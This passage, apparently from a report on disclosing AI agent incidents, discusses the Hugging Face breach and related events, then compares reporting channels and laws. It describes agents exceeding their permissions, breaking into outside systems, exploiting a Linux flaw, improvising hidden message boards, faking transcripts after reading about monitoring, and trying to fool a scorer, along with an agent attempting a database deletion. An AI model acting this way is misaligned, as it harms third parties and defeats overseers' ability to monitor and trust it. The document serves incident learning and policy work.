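The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also published an incident report about unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues link to it when they note that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards. Nobody could have noticed that the behaviour recurs if every report had given no more detail than "agents exceeded their permissions".

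Readers can check parts of the Hugging Face story because two companies kept separate logs. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on Organization 1's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and it had seen the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Readers can't check the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents this way, because they depend on data that OpenAI holds and only a few outsiders have seen. Anthropic's cases have no second public account, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

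Wijk and colleagues tested whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

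Access to the transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. After Hugging Face's timeline came out, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that read only the earlier explanation might lock away its answer keys but do nothing about agents trying to fool the scorer.

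### Why companies hold details back

The breach itself provides some evidence that detail helps attackers. OpenAI reports that on 19 July its agents retrieved published attack code for a known Linux flaw, adapted it and used it to gain more control over OpenAI's servers. People can do the same with a report that contains a working attack.

Detail can also expose customers and bystanders. The three organisations in Anthropic's cases never agreed to be tested, and a full transcript would show strangers how to get into their systems. When Anthropic published its post, it had not yet reached one of them, so that organisation may not have known it had anything to fix.

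A newer worry is that AI models will learn what their developers monitor by reading published reports. The Hugging Face breach offers some support for this. The agents read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had solved each task. OpenAI had not built that check, as far as Wijk and colleagues understand, but the agents still put a lot of work into faking or editing their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful fakes. The published description of monitoring changed the agents' behavior even though it did not match the system they were in.

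This happened because the agents looked the paper up while working. It is much less clear whether incident reports in a model's training data would have a similar effect. Readers argued about this in the comments on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the web forum LessWrong. One wanted the report to name an agent that had refused to join the attack, hoping future models would follow its example. Another thought the effect was too small to be worth considering. The first reader proposed training a model on versions of the report with and without the name, but nobody in the exchange had a result. If reports do shape models, accounts of agents that stop and ask might do some good.

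Companies should not publish exactly how their monitors work or what those monitors miss. METR argued in October 2026 that firms should protect these tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Companies can usually still describe what an agent did without describing the monitor.

### Why secrecy can be worse

A company can also use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing details. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights probably the most embarrassing part of OpenAI's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled a related outage in early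 July did not realise that the agents were communicating, or understand why it mattered.

None of this helps an attacker, and it is some of the most useful material in the report. Any company that tests agents can ask who has the authority to stop a run when the first alert arrives. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these paragraphs. If it had cut them and cited security, though, readers would have had no way to tell that they contained nothing useful to an attacker.

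Specific reports also lead people to act. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and identified its three incidents the next day, a month before OpenAI's full technical report. Anthropic's own problem turned out to have a different cause. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, so Claude had not escaped from anything. For its search, Anthropic needed to know only that agents in a supposedly sealed test had reached real systems. The middle version of Tarn Ledger's report gives about that much detail. Knowing which flaw OpenAI's agents had exploited would not have helped Anthropic's search.

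Research on ordinary software supports the claim that attackers often know about a flaw before it is disclosed. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) examines 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, for an average of 312 days. It also supports the view that disclosure helps attackers, because the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times once flaws known to a few skilled attackers became available to many more people. The study covers only flaws that attackers had already exploited, so it can't show how often attackers know about flaws in general.

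Publication also prompts companies to fix flaws sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Together, the two studies favour warning the company privately, then publishing on a fixed date. Many security researchers already do this, often with a 90-day limit.

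### Agent failures often have no patch

The details of a software flaw can be withheld until the vendor has written a patch and customers have installed it, at which point they lose most of their value to attackers. JFrog's flaws followed this course. OpenAI reported the first on 6 July, and Willison notes that by 28 July JFrog's release notes listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The long technical report came a month later.

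OpenAI blocked the first flaw on 5 and 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on the 7th. By the 8th, agents were exploiting a different flaw in the same server and had found another way to leave each other messages. Each flaw could be patched, but there was no patch to stop a group of agents from looking for a way out when their tasks were impossible.

Pustozerova and colleagues explain the difference by who needs protection. Ordinary security reports are based on the assumption that an attacker exploits a weakness and harms the system's operator, and that a patch makes the system safer. In a safety incident, outsiders may need protection from the AI system itself. The paper does not settle how to balance the detail needed to reproduce the event against privacy and intellectual property.

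The cause of a blocked action is a useful guide to how much to release. If an attacker planted instructions, the record resembles a vulnerability report, and the exact text of those instructions should go first to people who can defend against them. If the agent overreached on its own, there is usually no attacker to help and no patch to wait for, so a company that delays publication until the problem is fixed may wait forever. The company should instead publish the pattern immediately and withhold only the details that expose its own systems.

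### Delay, totals and outside reviewers

Delaying the release of operational details works when the company sets a date for it. If a patch for a flaw is coming, the date depends on when the patch is released, with a limit in case the vendor is slow. For anything else, the company should choose a date to reconsider each withheld item and record that date in the evidence file. A company can also release information in stages. Hugging Face gave the basic facts within days of the intrusion and the technical timeline eleven days after that.

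Publishing only totals gives attackers very little, but it doesn't help defenders much either. Anthropic's figures work out to about one affected run in 23,500, which suggests that such events were rare in its tests. Another company couldn't learn from that figure that it should check whether its "sealed" test machines can reach the internet, but it could learn this from a few sentences of narrative. Totals are therefore a useful supplement to individual accounts but a poor replacement for them. They can also reveal more than they seem to when someone compares several editions.

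Independent reviewers can best address the suspicion that a company is hiding something, because they can read what the public can't. They can examine safeguards as well as incidents. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Details of such vulnerabilities should not be public at first.

A review's value depends on who sets its terms. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. The reviewers could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it even from its own researchers. They had little time, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They warn that it tended to adopt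 the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

Some readers on LessWrong concluded that the result was not independent at all. One pointed out that METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted powers closer to those of the US agency that investigates air crashes. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

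The critics are right about the terms, but the review still gave outsiders a different account of the agents' motive and a test of whether the data were complete, which OpenAI's word alone could not have done. Access also improved when the investigators complained. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added a set of 1,196 chosen by a simpler and broader search. A company that expects a review could agree to that kind of access at the start, let the reviewers choose the sample, and state publicly what each redaction concerns.

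According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that AI companies log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few near misses would justify that cost. For an event the size of Tarn Ledger's, an engineer from another firm could read the evidence file in an afternoon under a confidentiality agreement, then add a line to the shared report saying whether the report omits anything important.

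## Choosing who receives the report and what protection the sender has

Tarn Ledger now has a public account of its blocked deletion and a technical account for named recipients, but it still has to decide where to send them. The choice affects who learns from the report, how much of it becomes public and how others could use it in court. The table compares the main candidates. SAFE, the industry exchange whose draft rules would cover some near misses, is still a proposal.

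| Recipient | Accepts | Who sees the report | What becomes public | Does a blocked action qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | Faults in its own product | The developer's staff | Often nothing, or a line in the release notes | Yes, if the product contributed |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Member companies | Very little | In principle, but only members can share |
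| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Attacks on AI systems and failures in use | MITRE, then a trusted group | Very little | Probably, if it concerns security |
| SAFE (draft) | Agent security incidents and near misses | The exchange and affected organisations | Factual reports and general advice | Sometimes |
| AI Incident Database | Mainly harmful events | Anyone | The report | Rarely |
| Regulator | Events listed in law | Officials | Totals, or nothing | Almost never |

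### The developer and anyone the agent reached

The developer should usually receive the report first, because only the developer can change the harness for every customer. If twenty customers report the same failure, the developer can also see a pattern that no single customer could. But the developer has no general duty to share what it learns, so people who run other agents may never hear about the failure.

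If the block exposed a flaw in ordinary software, the report should go to whoever handles vulnerabilities in that software. Vulnerability reports often go through different channels from incident reports. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle, a new scheme for vulnerabilities that AI discovers, does not replace the existing channels for active incidents.

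When an agent accesses another organisation's system, the owner needs to know quickly. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing 50 petabytes of data after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later, by emailing a public mailbox.

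Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, admitted the company should have been much faster. He said it contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has found something, but he did not commit to a deadline. He also said some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know at once. A sender can satisfy both by sending a short notice marked "unconfirmed" and following up with the details. It also helps to find a security contact in advance for each organisation whose systems the agents can reach.

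### Confidential groups

Companies can share more with a closed group than they would publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an agreement for members to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This scheme was on the agenda of a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), NIST's slides from the workshop, defines information sharing as a continuous exchange for "collective learning and prevention", and incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body about a qualifying event. A blocked action fits the definition of information sharing much better.

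Tarn Ledger can't use the Forum, though, because only companies that build the most advanced models can join. It also won't see what the members tell one another, and outsiders can't check whether any member has told the others about a blocked action.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has a more accessible scheme. Its AI Incident Sharing initiative, which began in 2024, takes reports through a web form and passes anonymised data to a trusted group of organisations. MITRE considers submitters for membership of the group, which gives companies a reason to contribute. The scheme grew out of MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so it suits a report of a stopped prompt injection better than a report of an agent that went looking for a token on its own.

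### Public databases and FLARE-AI

The AI Incident Database is open to everyone, but it mostly records harms. According to the database, its founder began work in 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes and had no shared record of them. The database's slide deck *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains that he chose the word "incident" because "accident" and "failure" leave out intended harm, and "vulnerability" and "hazard" don't describe events.

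A blocked action is an event, so it passes that test. But *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) found that the database was limited to tangible harms from deployed systems and did not track near misses. Wei and Heim add that most of its top contributors come from civil society, and that databases of this kind often lack the information needed to learn from an event. A company's report of its own blocked action, with the sequence of steps intact, would be an unusual submission, and the editors would decide whether to include it.

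FLARE-AI is a reporting tool that can send one report to several recipients. Before designing it, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). They found that the channels were hard to find, collected different information and used incompatible categories. Someone who found a flaw affecting a dozen developers might spend a day or more filling in forms. MIT's AI Risk Initiative contributed to the project, and 49 experts from 32 organisations took part.

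FLARE-AI uses three opening questions to choose the right form, so the reporter doesn't have to decide whether something is a flaw, a vulnerability or an incident. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The tool then produces a machine-readable file and suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive it. It does not accept child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to hold in many places, and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

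When Zhu and colleagues released the demonstration in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the tool gives the reporter a list of targets and a file to download, so it saves some writing but can't yet guarantee delivery.

Zhu and colleagues were writing for outside researchers, who want as many affected developers as possible to read the same report. A company describing its own defences wants to limit who reads the details. If it sends one file to both the developer and a public database, that file can contain only what the public may read. The tool selects recipients in advance, so Tarn Ledger would have to untick the databases before sending its technical version.

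A shared format would reduce the work further. NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870* describes an international standard for the minimum data in an AI incident report. The standard defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in" harm, which would include a serious action that was blocked. It does not specify who should report, when or to whom.

### The SAFE proposal

SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, is the most direct attempt so far to collect near misses from companies that run agents. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance grew from about two dozen organisations to more than 120 in its first week.

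The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the draft on 4 August and asked for comments. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the drafters.

Axios lists three kinds of event that members would have to report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation.
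- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report "certain near misses". The third kind of event may itself involve only blocked actions, since an agent can probe a system for hours without getting in. It is reportable because the operator had a suspicion and the agent carried on.

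Tarn Ledger's case is less clear. Its agent tried to delete the company's own database, so no third party's system was involved and no confidential information leaked. The near-miss clause might not help, because even a successful deletion would fall outside the three kinds of event. The same is arguably true of PocketOS, whose agent destroyed its owner's data using its owner's account. The draft is a response to agents that broke into other organisations, and its scope reflects that. If SAFE is to cover the damage that ordinary customers suffer, its members should add a fourth kind of event, destructive actions inside the operator's own systems.

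Members would have to preserve a broad range of evidence, including prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a commentary from a company that makes web agents, counts nine categories, including human approvals. It argues that such a list also determines which events an institution can see, because an event that leaves none of this evidence will not produce a usable report. This warning is fair for blocked calls in particular, since some logs record the decision but omit the call's arguments.

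If Tarn Ledger's agent had instead broken into a client's system and exposed customer data on Monday 14 September 2026, and the company had noticed the same day, it would face these deadlines under the draft.

| When | What the member would do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisation | 14 September |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data was exposed | 17 September |
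| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report | 18 September |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report | 14 October |
| 90 days | Provide an update on the remedy | 13 December |

Cybersecurity Dive quotes two qualifications. The 72-hour deadline applies to a "credible" exposure, and the public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". The second is broad enough to let a nervous company delay publication for a long time. The deadlines also depend on when they are counted from. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Australian breach, so a deadline counted from the breach itself would have passed before anyone knew about it.

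Under a passage of the draft that Axios quotes, a member company whose agent mistook a real system for a simulation would still have to report the incident, though it could offer the mistake as an explanation. This rule would have covered Anthropic's three break-ins, which happened during tests that were supposed to be sealed.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports, and would recommend controls. The Linux Foundation promises that governance will be neutral, with no single vendor in control, and that findings will apply equally to open and proprietary systems. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". A company that fears an investigation may care more about what those agencies can read in the exchange than about whether they control it.

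As of mid-October 2026, SAFE was still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed the draft in early September as the alliance's current request for comments. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announced on 19 October that the software company was joining the alliance, does not mention SAFE. There was no public sign that members had adopted the rules or that anyone had filed a report.

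OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined either. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that Google and Meta had also not joined. When a journalist asked about OpenAI, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, replied that several big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants, but he didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them. Without these developers, SAFE could still collect reports from companies that use their models, but would have no commitment from the people who can retrain those models or explain their behaviour.

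### How NASA persuades pilots to report

The Linux Foundation and NVIDIA both cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports.

A pilot who makes a mistake, such as flying at the wrong altitude, describes it on a form. The top of the form is a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, send it back as proof of filing and keep no copy. They remove other identifying details from the report and put it in a database that anyone can search.

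The strip matters if the FAA finds out about the mistake another way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot filed within ten days and the mistake was inadvertent. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with a recent violation can't use it. NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

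TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* states that this has produced more than a million reports, with no breach of a reporter's identity. Pilots probably file for several reasons, and the strip gives even those who don't care about other people's safety a reason to do so.

SAFE's backers describe NASA's aviation reporting system loosely. The Linux Foundation says it is a way to analyse flight accidents, but accidents are excluded from the programme's protection and go to a different agency. NVIDIA's Justin Boitano told Axios that an agent's harness is like a flight recorder, and that experts with access to it could work out which controls the industry needs. Flight recorders are mainly used by accident investigators, while NASA relies on what pilots choose to write. SAFE would combine the two by asking companies to report their own failures voluntarily and to keep the full recording.

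### Why companies are in a different position from pilots

A pilot reports as an individual and mainly fears losing a licence. One agency controls that licence, so it can remove most of the fear by promising not to suspend it. SAFE's reporters are companies, which may face several regulators as well as customers, shareholders and business partners who can sue, and no single agency can promise that all of these parties will refrain from acting against the company.

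Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would be a legal promise that nobody will use a report against the organisation that made it. TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". An industry alliance could hardly say otherwise, because a private agreement can't take away the rights of people who never signed it.

TinyFish treats the lack of immunity as the main flaw and contrasts it with the protection pilots have. The contrast is right, but copying the pilots' immunity would not solve the problem, because it protects them only from the FAA. A passenger who is hurt can still sue the airline. A company like Tarn Ledger, which has no regulator for its coding agents, would gain little from a waiver of fines and would still worry about lawsuits from its clients.

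De-identification is also harder for companies than for pilots. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and many have flown at the wrong altitude, but only a handful of developers could have sent a report about an unreleased model that escaped from a cyber test. TinyFish notes that the draft lists de-identification as a principle but doesn't yet have a process for it, and that reports would go to the alliance itself. Competitors run the alliance, and the draft expects a public report within 30 days in any case.

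The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme would be a closer model. It allows an airline that discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes the cause to avoid a civil penalty. The reporter is a company, and the protection depends on a remedy that the FAA accepts. SAFE's 90-day update would fit that arrangement well if a regulator ever offered something in return for it.

Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams exchange threat intelligence without immunity, so he may be right. But threat intelligence usually describes an outside attacker, while a report that a company's own agent broke into somebody else's system is closer to an admission. The draft also imposes no obligations yet, so enthusiasm for it is weak evidence that companies will send such reports.

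### What a court could demand

In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. This would normally cover an evidence file. TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer can request the same traces that a company keeps so that others can learn. Lawmakers can limit discovery, as they have in aviation, where federal law restricts what litigants can obtain from cockpit voice recordings. No equivalent law covers an agent's trace.

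The legal risk from recording a blocked action usually comes later, if a similar action succeeds. Nobody can sue Tarn Ledger over a deletion that never happened. But suppose that in December another agent finds another old token and deletes a client's payroll data. The client's lawyers would ask for the September file because it shows that the company already knew about powerful tokens in old settings files. That could make it harder for the company to argue that the deletion was unforeseeable.

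Experts interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) disagree about whether reporting is too legally risky for companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, said that a reporting requirement could open companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, said that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because a company that took part, learned from other companies' reports and made improvements would have evidence that it acted reasonably.

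The file helps Tarn Ledger's defence if the company removed every full-control token in September, but would seriously harm it if the company filed the report and changed nothing. The company should therefore fix the cause before it shares the report, or at least set a date for the fix and name the person responsible, and keep proof that the work was done.

Deleting the trace is risky, because once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, American courts require it to preserve relevant evidence and can penalise it for failing to. Hiring a lawyer does not make everything confidential either. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One, now a member of the alliance behind SAFE, argued that a forensic report was protected because its lawyers had commissioned it for litigation. A federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over, partly because it would have needed a similar report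 anyway. An analysis of a blocked action is even more clearly an ordinary business record.

The category a company gives an event can also determine who responds, which plan they follow and whether a duty to report applies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A contract may require Tarn Ledger to tell clients about any "security incident" without defining the term. If its engineers record a blocked deletion as an incident, a client may later ask why it wasn't told. The label "blocked action, no effect on data" is more accurate and less likely to lead to that dispute.

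### Two American laws that protect shared information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". According to FMG Law's *Improving communication between government and industry leaders*, when a company sends such material to the federal government, the public can't obtain it through a freedom of information request, the company doesn't lose legal privileges by sharing it, and regulators can't base enforcement on it. The Act also limits liability for sharing between companies.

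The information has to meet the Act's definitions. Text that an attacker planted to hijack an agent is a good candidate for a threat indicator, and a rule that blocks it may be a defensive measure. An agent overreaching on its own is harder to fit under these definitions because they focus on attackers and security weaknesses. Tarn Ledger might argue that the over-powerful token was a security weakness, but the note about Dana Whitlock's dislike of questions would probably not qualify.

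Even for information that qualifies, the protection covers only the sharing, not the event. If an agent damages a client's data, the client can still sue over the damage. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for short periods, so a company should confirm that it is in force before relying on it.

American health care has stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send information about errors and near misses to a registered patient safety organisation. What it prepares for that purpose, including candid discussion of why an error happened, is privileged, so with narrow exceptions a patient's lawyer can't obtain it or use it in court. The patient's medical record is not privileged, so the lawyer can still find out what happened to the patient.

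The same division would suit AI agents. An injured client could still obtain the original evidence in the trace, as with a medical record, while the company's analysis and its report to an exchange would be privileged. Engineers could then write honestly about causes. There would still be disputes over which records are privileged. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court decided that hospitals could not use the federal privilege to withhold records that state law already required them to keep. Any privilege for AI reports would raise the same question wherever another law requires a log. The 2005 Act itself covers only health care providers, so Tarn Ledger can't use it.

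### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

Wei and Heim cover nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Eight of them have reporting systems beyond independent databases. Wei and Heim describe each system along seven dimensions, including its goal, who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards.

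Wei and Heim find that a reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A system can aim at learning, so that others avoid the same mistake, or at accountability, so that someone answers for the harm. Systems that try to do both are rare, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer a report. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for the two goals. SAFE is meant to promote learning without blame, yet it sets firm deadlines, calls for public reports and leaves everyone's legal rights intact. It would have some of the burdens of an accountability system without the power to enforce them.

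Compulsory reporting suits serious harm, which is hard to hide and fairly easy to define. It works badly for near misses, because a regulator can't easily detect an unreported event that caused no harm. A company facing a penalty for missed reports might also report every false block, leaving the regulator with thousands of entries to read. Jeanmarie proposes the same split for AI, with mandatory reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and similar events, and voluntary reports of near misses.

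Voluntary reporting can reach high coverage. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, even though American law doesn't require anyone to report them. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic control staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed. Reporting a bird strike doesn't embarrass anyone, though, so the figure shows what voluntary reporting can achieve when it carries no risk for the reporter.

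After an agent's action is blocked, the company that runs the agent knows the task, the developer knows what changed in the product, and the owner of the target system may have its own log of the refused request. A single reporting channel for developers would miss much of this information. Aviation handles the problem with at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, dispatchers and technicians. Engineers who work with agents have more in common with these staff than the engineers' employers do, so a confidential channel for engineers would copy NASA's system more faithfully than SAFE does. It would also need to protect them from being sacked for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

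### What the law already requires

Several laws require reports about AI, but their authors wrote them for severe events. The table gives the main deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Could a stopped action count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
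| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Normally no |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In one narrow case |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Probably in the same case |

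The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so an action that a safeguard stopped does not qualify. Article 73, the Act's rule on reporting serious incidents, will also have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. The code of practice is voluntary, but it explains how developers of the most capable models can meet a duty in the Act that already applies to them.

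California's exception covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls or monitoring. The deception need not cause harm, so a caught attempt could qualify. But it must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Few blocked actions will show such a risk. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, with a shorter reporting deadline.

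California offers some confidentiality to those who report incidents. The state's emergency office receives the reports, which are exempt from public records requests, and will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. These protections do not give a developer immunity in court.

A company checking these duties should look at the whole run as well as the blocked action, because something reportable may have happened earlier. For example, an agent might send a file of salaries to an outside address before its attempted deletion is blocked. The blocked deletion would be a near miss, but sending the salaries would be a personal data breach, and in the EU the company would generally have 72 hours to tell its data protection authority.

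Tarn Ledger finds nothing like that in its trace, so it has nothing to report to a regulator. It sends the technical version to the agent's developer, which can check whether the September update widened file access. It can send the public version to MITRE and the AI Incident Database once the company has removed its full-control tokens and Whitlock has read the text. If SAFE opens, it could send that version there too, but its lawyer should first find out where the exchange stores reports, which agencies can observe it and whether members can ask for the evidence file.

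## Moderating a report before publication

When an exchange receives Tarn Ledger's report, its staff have not seen the evidence file and may never have heard of the company. They have to decide whether the blocked deletion happened, whether the report is safe to publish, and how to describe the parts they can't confirm. A mistake could expose an employee, damage an innocent developer's reputation, or lead readers to try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

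### Who decides at each step

This suggested procedure combines the practice of two public registries with extra checks for private reports.

| Step | Who decides | What stops the report |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Intake staff | Malware, or material that is illegal to hold |
| Scan for private data | Privacy reviewer | A live credential or an identifiable person, until the sender removes it |
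| Check authenticity | Evidence reviewer | The sender can't support the account |
| Merge duplicates | Curator | The event already has a record, which the report then joins |
| Separate fact from inference | Curator | The central event turns out to be a guess |
| Review for misuse | Security reviewer | The report would work as attack instructions even after editing |
| Let named parties respond | Editor | A reply disproves the central event |
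| Assign an identifier | Curator | Nothing |
| Publish | Editor | Any reviewer's objection is still open |
| Correct or withdraw | Someone who did not approve the report | Not applicable |

In a small exchange, one person can do several of these jobs, but the person who checks the evidence should not also approve publication.

During quarantine, only reviewers can open the submission, and search indexes and automatic summaries exclude it. Senders should check how a recipient handles submissions awaiting review. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a page for reviewing submissions alongside its public pages, and the site's footer links to the queue. A company should assume that outsiders might read its submission before an editor does.

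The exchange then scans for private data again, preferably with different tools from the sender's. It should also check attachments, hidden characters and file properties, which often contain an author's name. If a reviewer finds a live credential, the exchange should tell the sender to revoke it and send a clean version, and should delete its own copy of the report.

### What two public registries require

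The Agent Incident Registry has published its admission process. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and collected 602 candidates. A curator reviewed every possible duplicate and merged 115 candidates into others, leaving 487 records. Each record needed a source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event or vulnerability. Another 52 leads had no such source, so the team quarantined them and excluded them from every statistic. The merges account for the entire drop from 602 to 487, so these figures don't show how many events the team ruled out for other reasons before it drew up the list of candidates.

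Kumar and colleagues preferred original sources, such as a vendor, researcher or court. When they couldn't get one, they accepted a secondary report, usually with less certainty. The confidence ratings, which are high for 457 records and medium for 30, describe the sourcing. A quotation shows that a source made a claim, but Kumar and colleagues warn that neither the quotation nor the registry's identifier confirms every detail of the claim.

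One curator made or settled the initial labels, such as whether the agent acted and whether anyone suffered harm. A second person then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This can catch omissions, but people tend to accept an answer they have already seen, so Kumar and colleagues are right not to report a measure of agreement. Blind labelling of a random sample would be a better test, though the agreement rate would still need careful interpretation. Since 38% of the records involve real harm, two people assigning that label at random in the same proportion would agree about 53% of the time (0.38² + 0.62²).

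Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Such a company could benefit from including failures that it claims its products prevent, or from describing a rival's products unflatteringly. There is no evidence that this happened, but a company that disputes a record needs someone independent to complain to. Kumar and colleagues planned a correction process separate from their employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data in early September 2026.

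Anyone can propose a record. The Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident* (2026) takes a source, a description of up to 2,000 characters and an email address, and lets the sender appear as "Anonymous". According to the registry's *About AIR* (2026), a rule engine classifies each record, and a curator reviews the result and writes down a reason for every override. Without a public source, Tarn Ledger's report would stay in quarantine and not reach these steps.

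The AI Incident Database also depends on public sources. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. They prefer primary documents, such as court filings or company disclosures, followed by independent reporting. A first-hand social media post is acceptable if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on the reporting tool, describes the database more narrowly, as collecting incidents that appeared in the news media.

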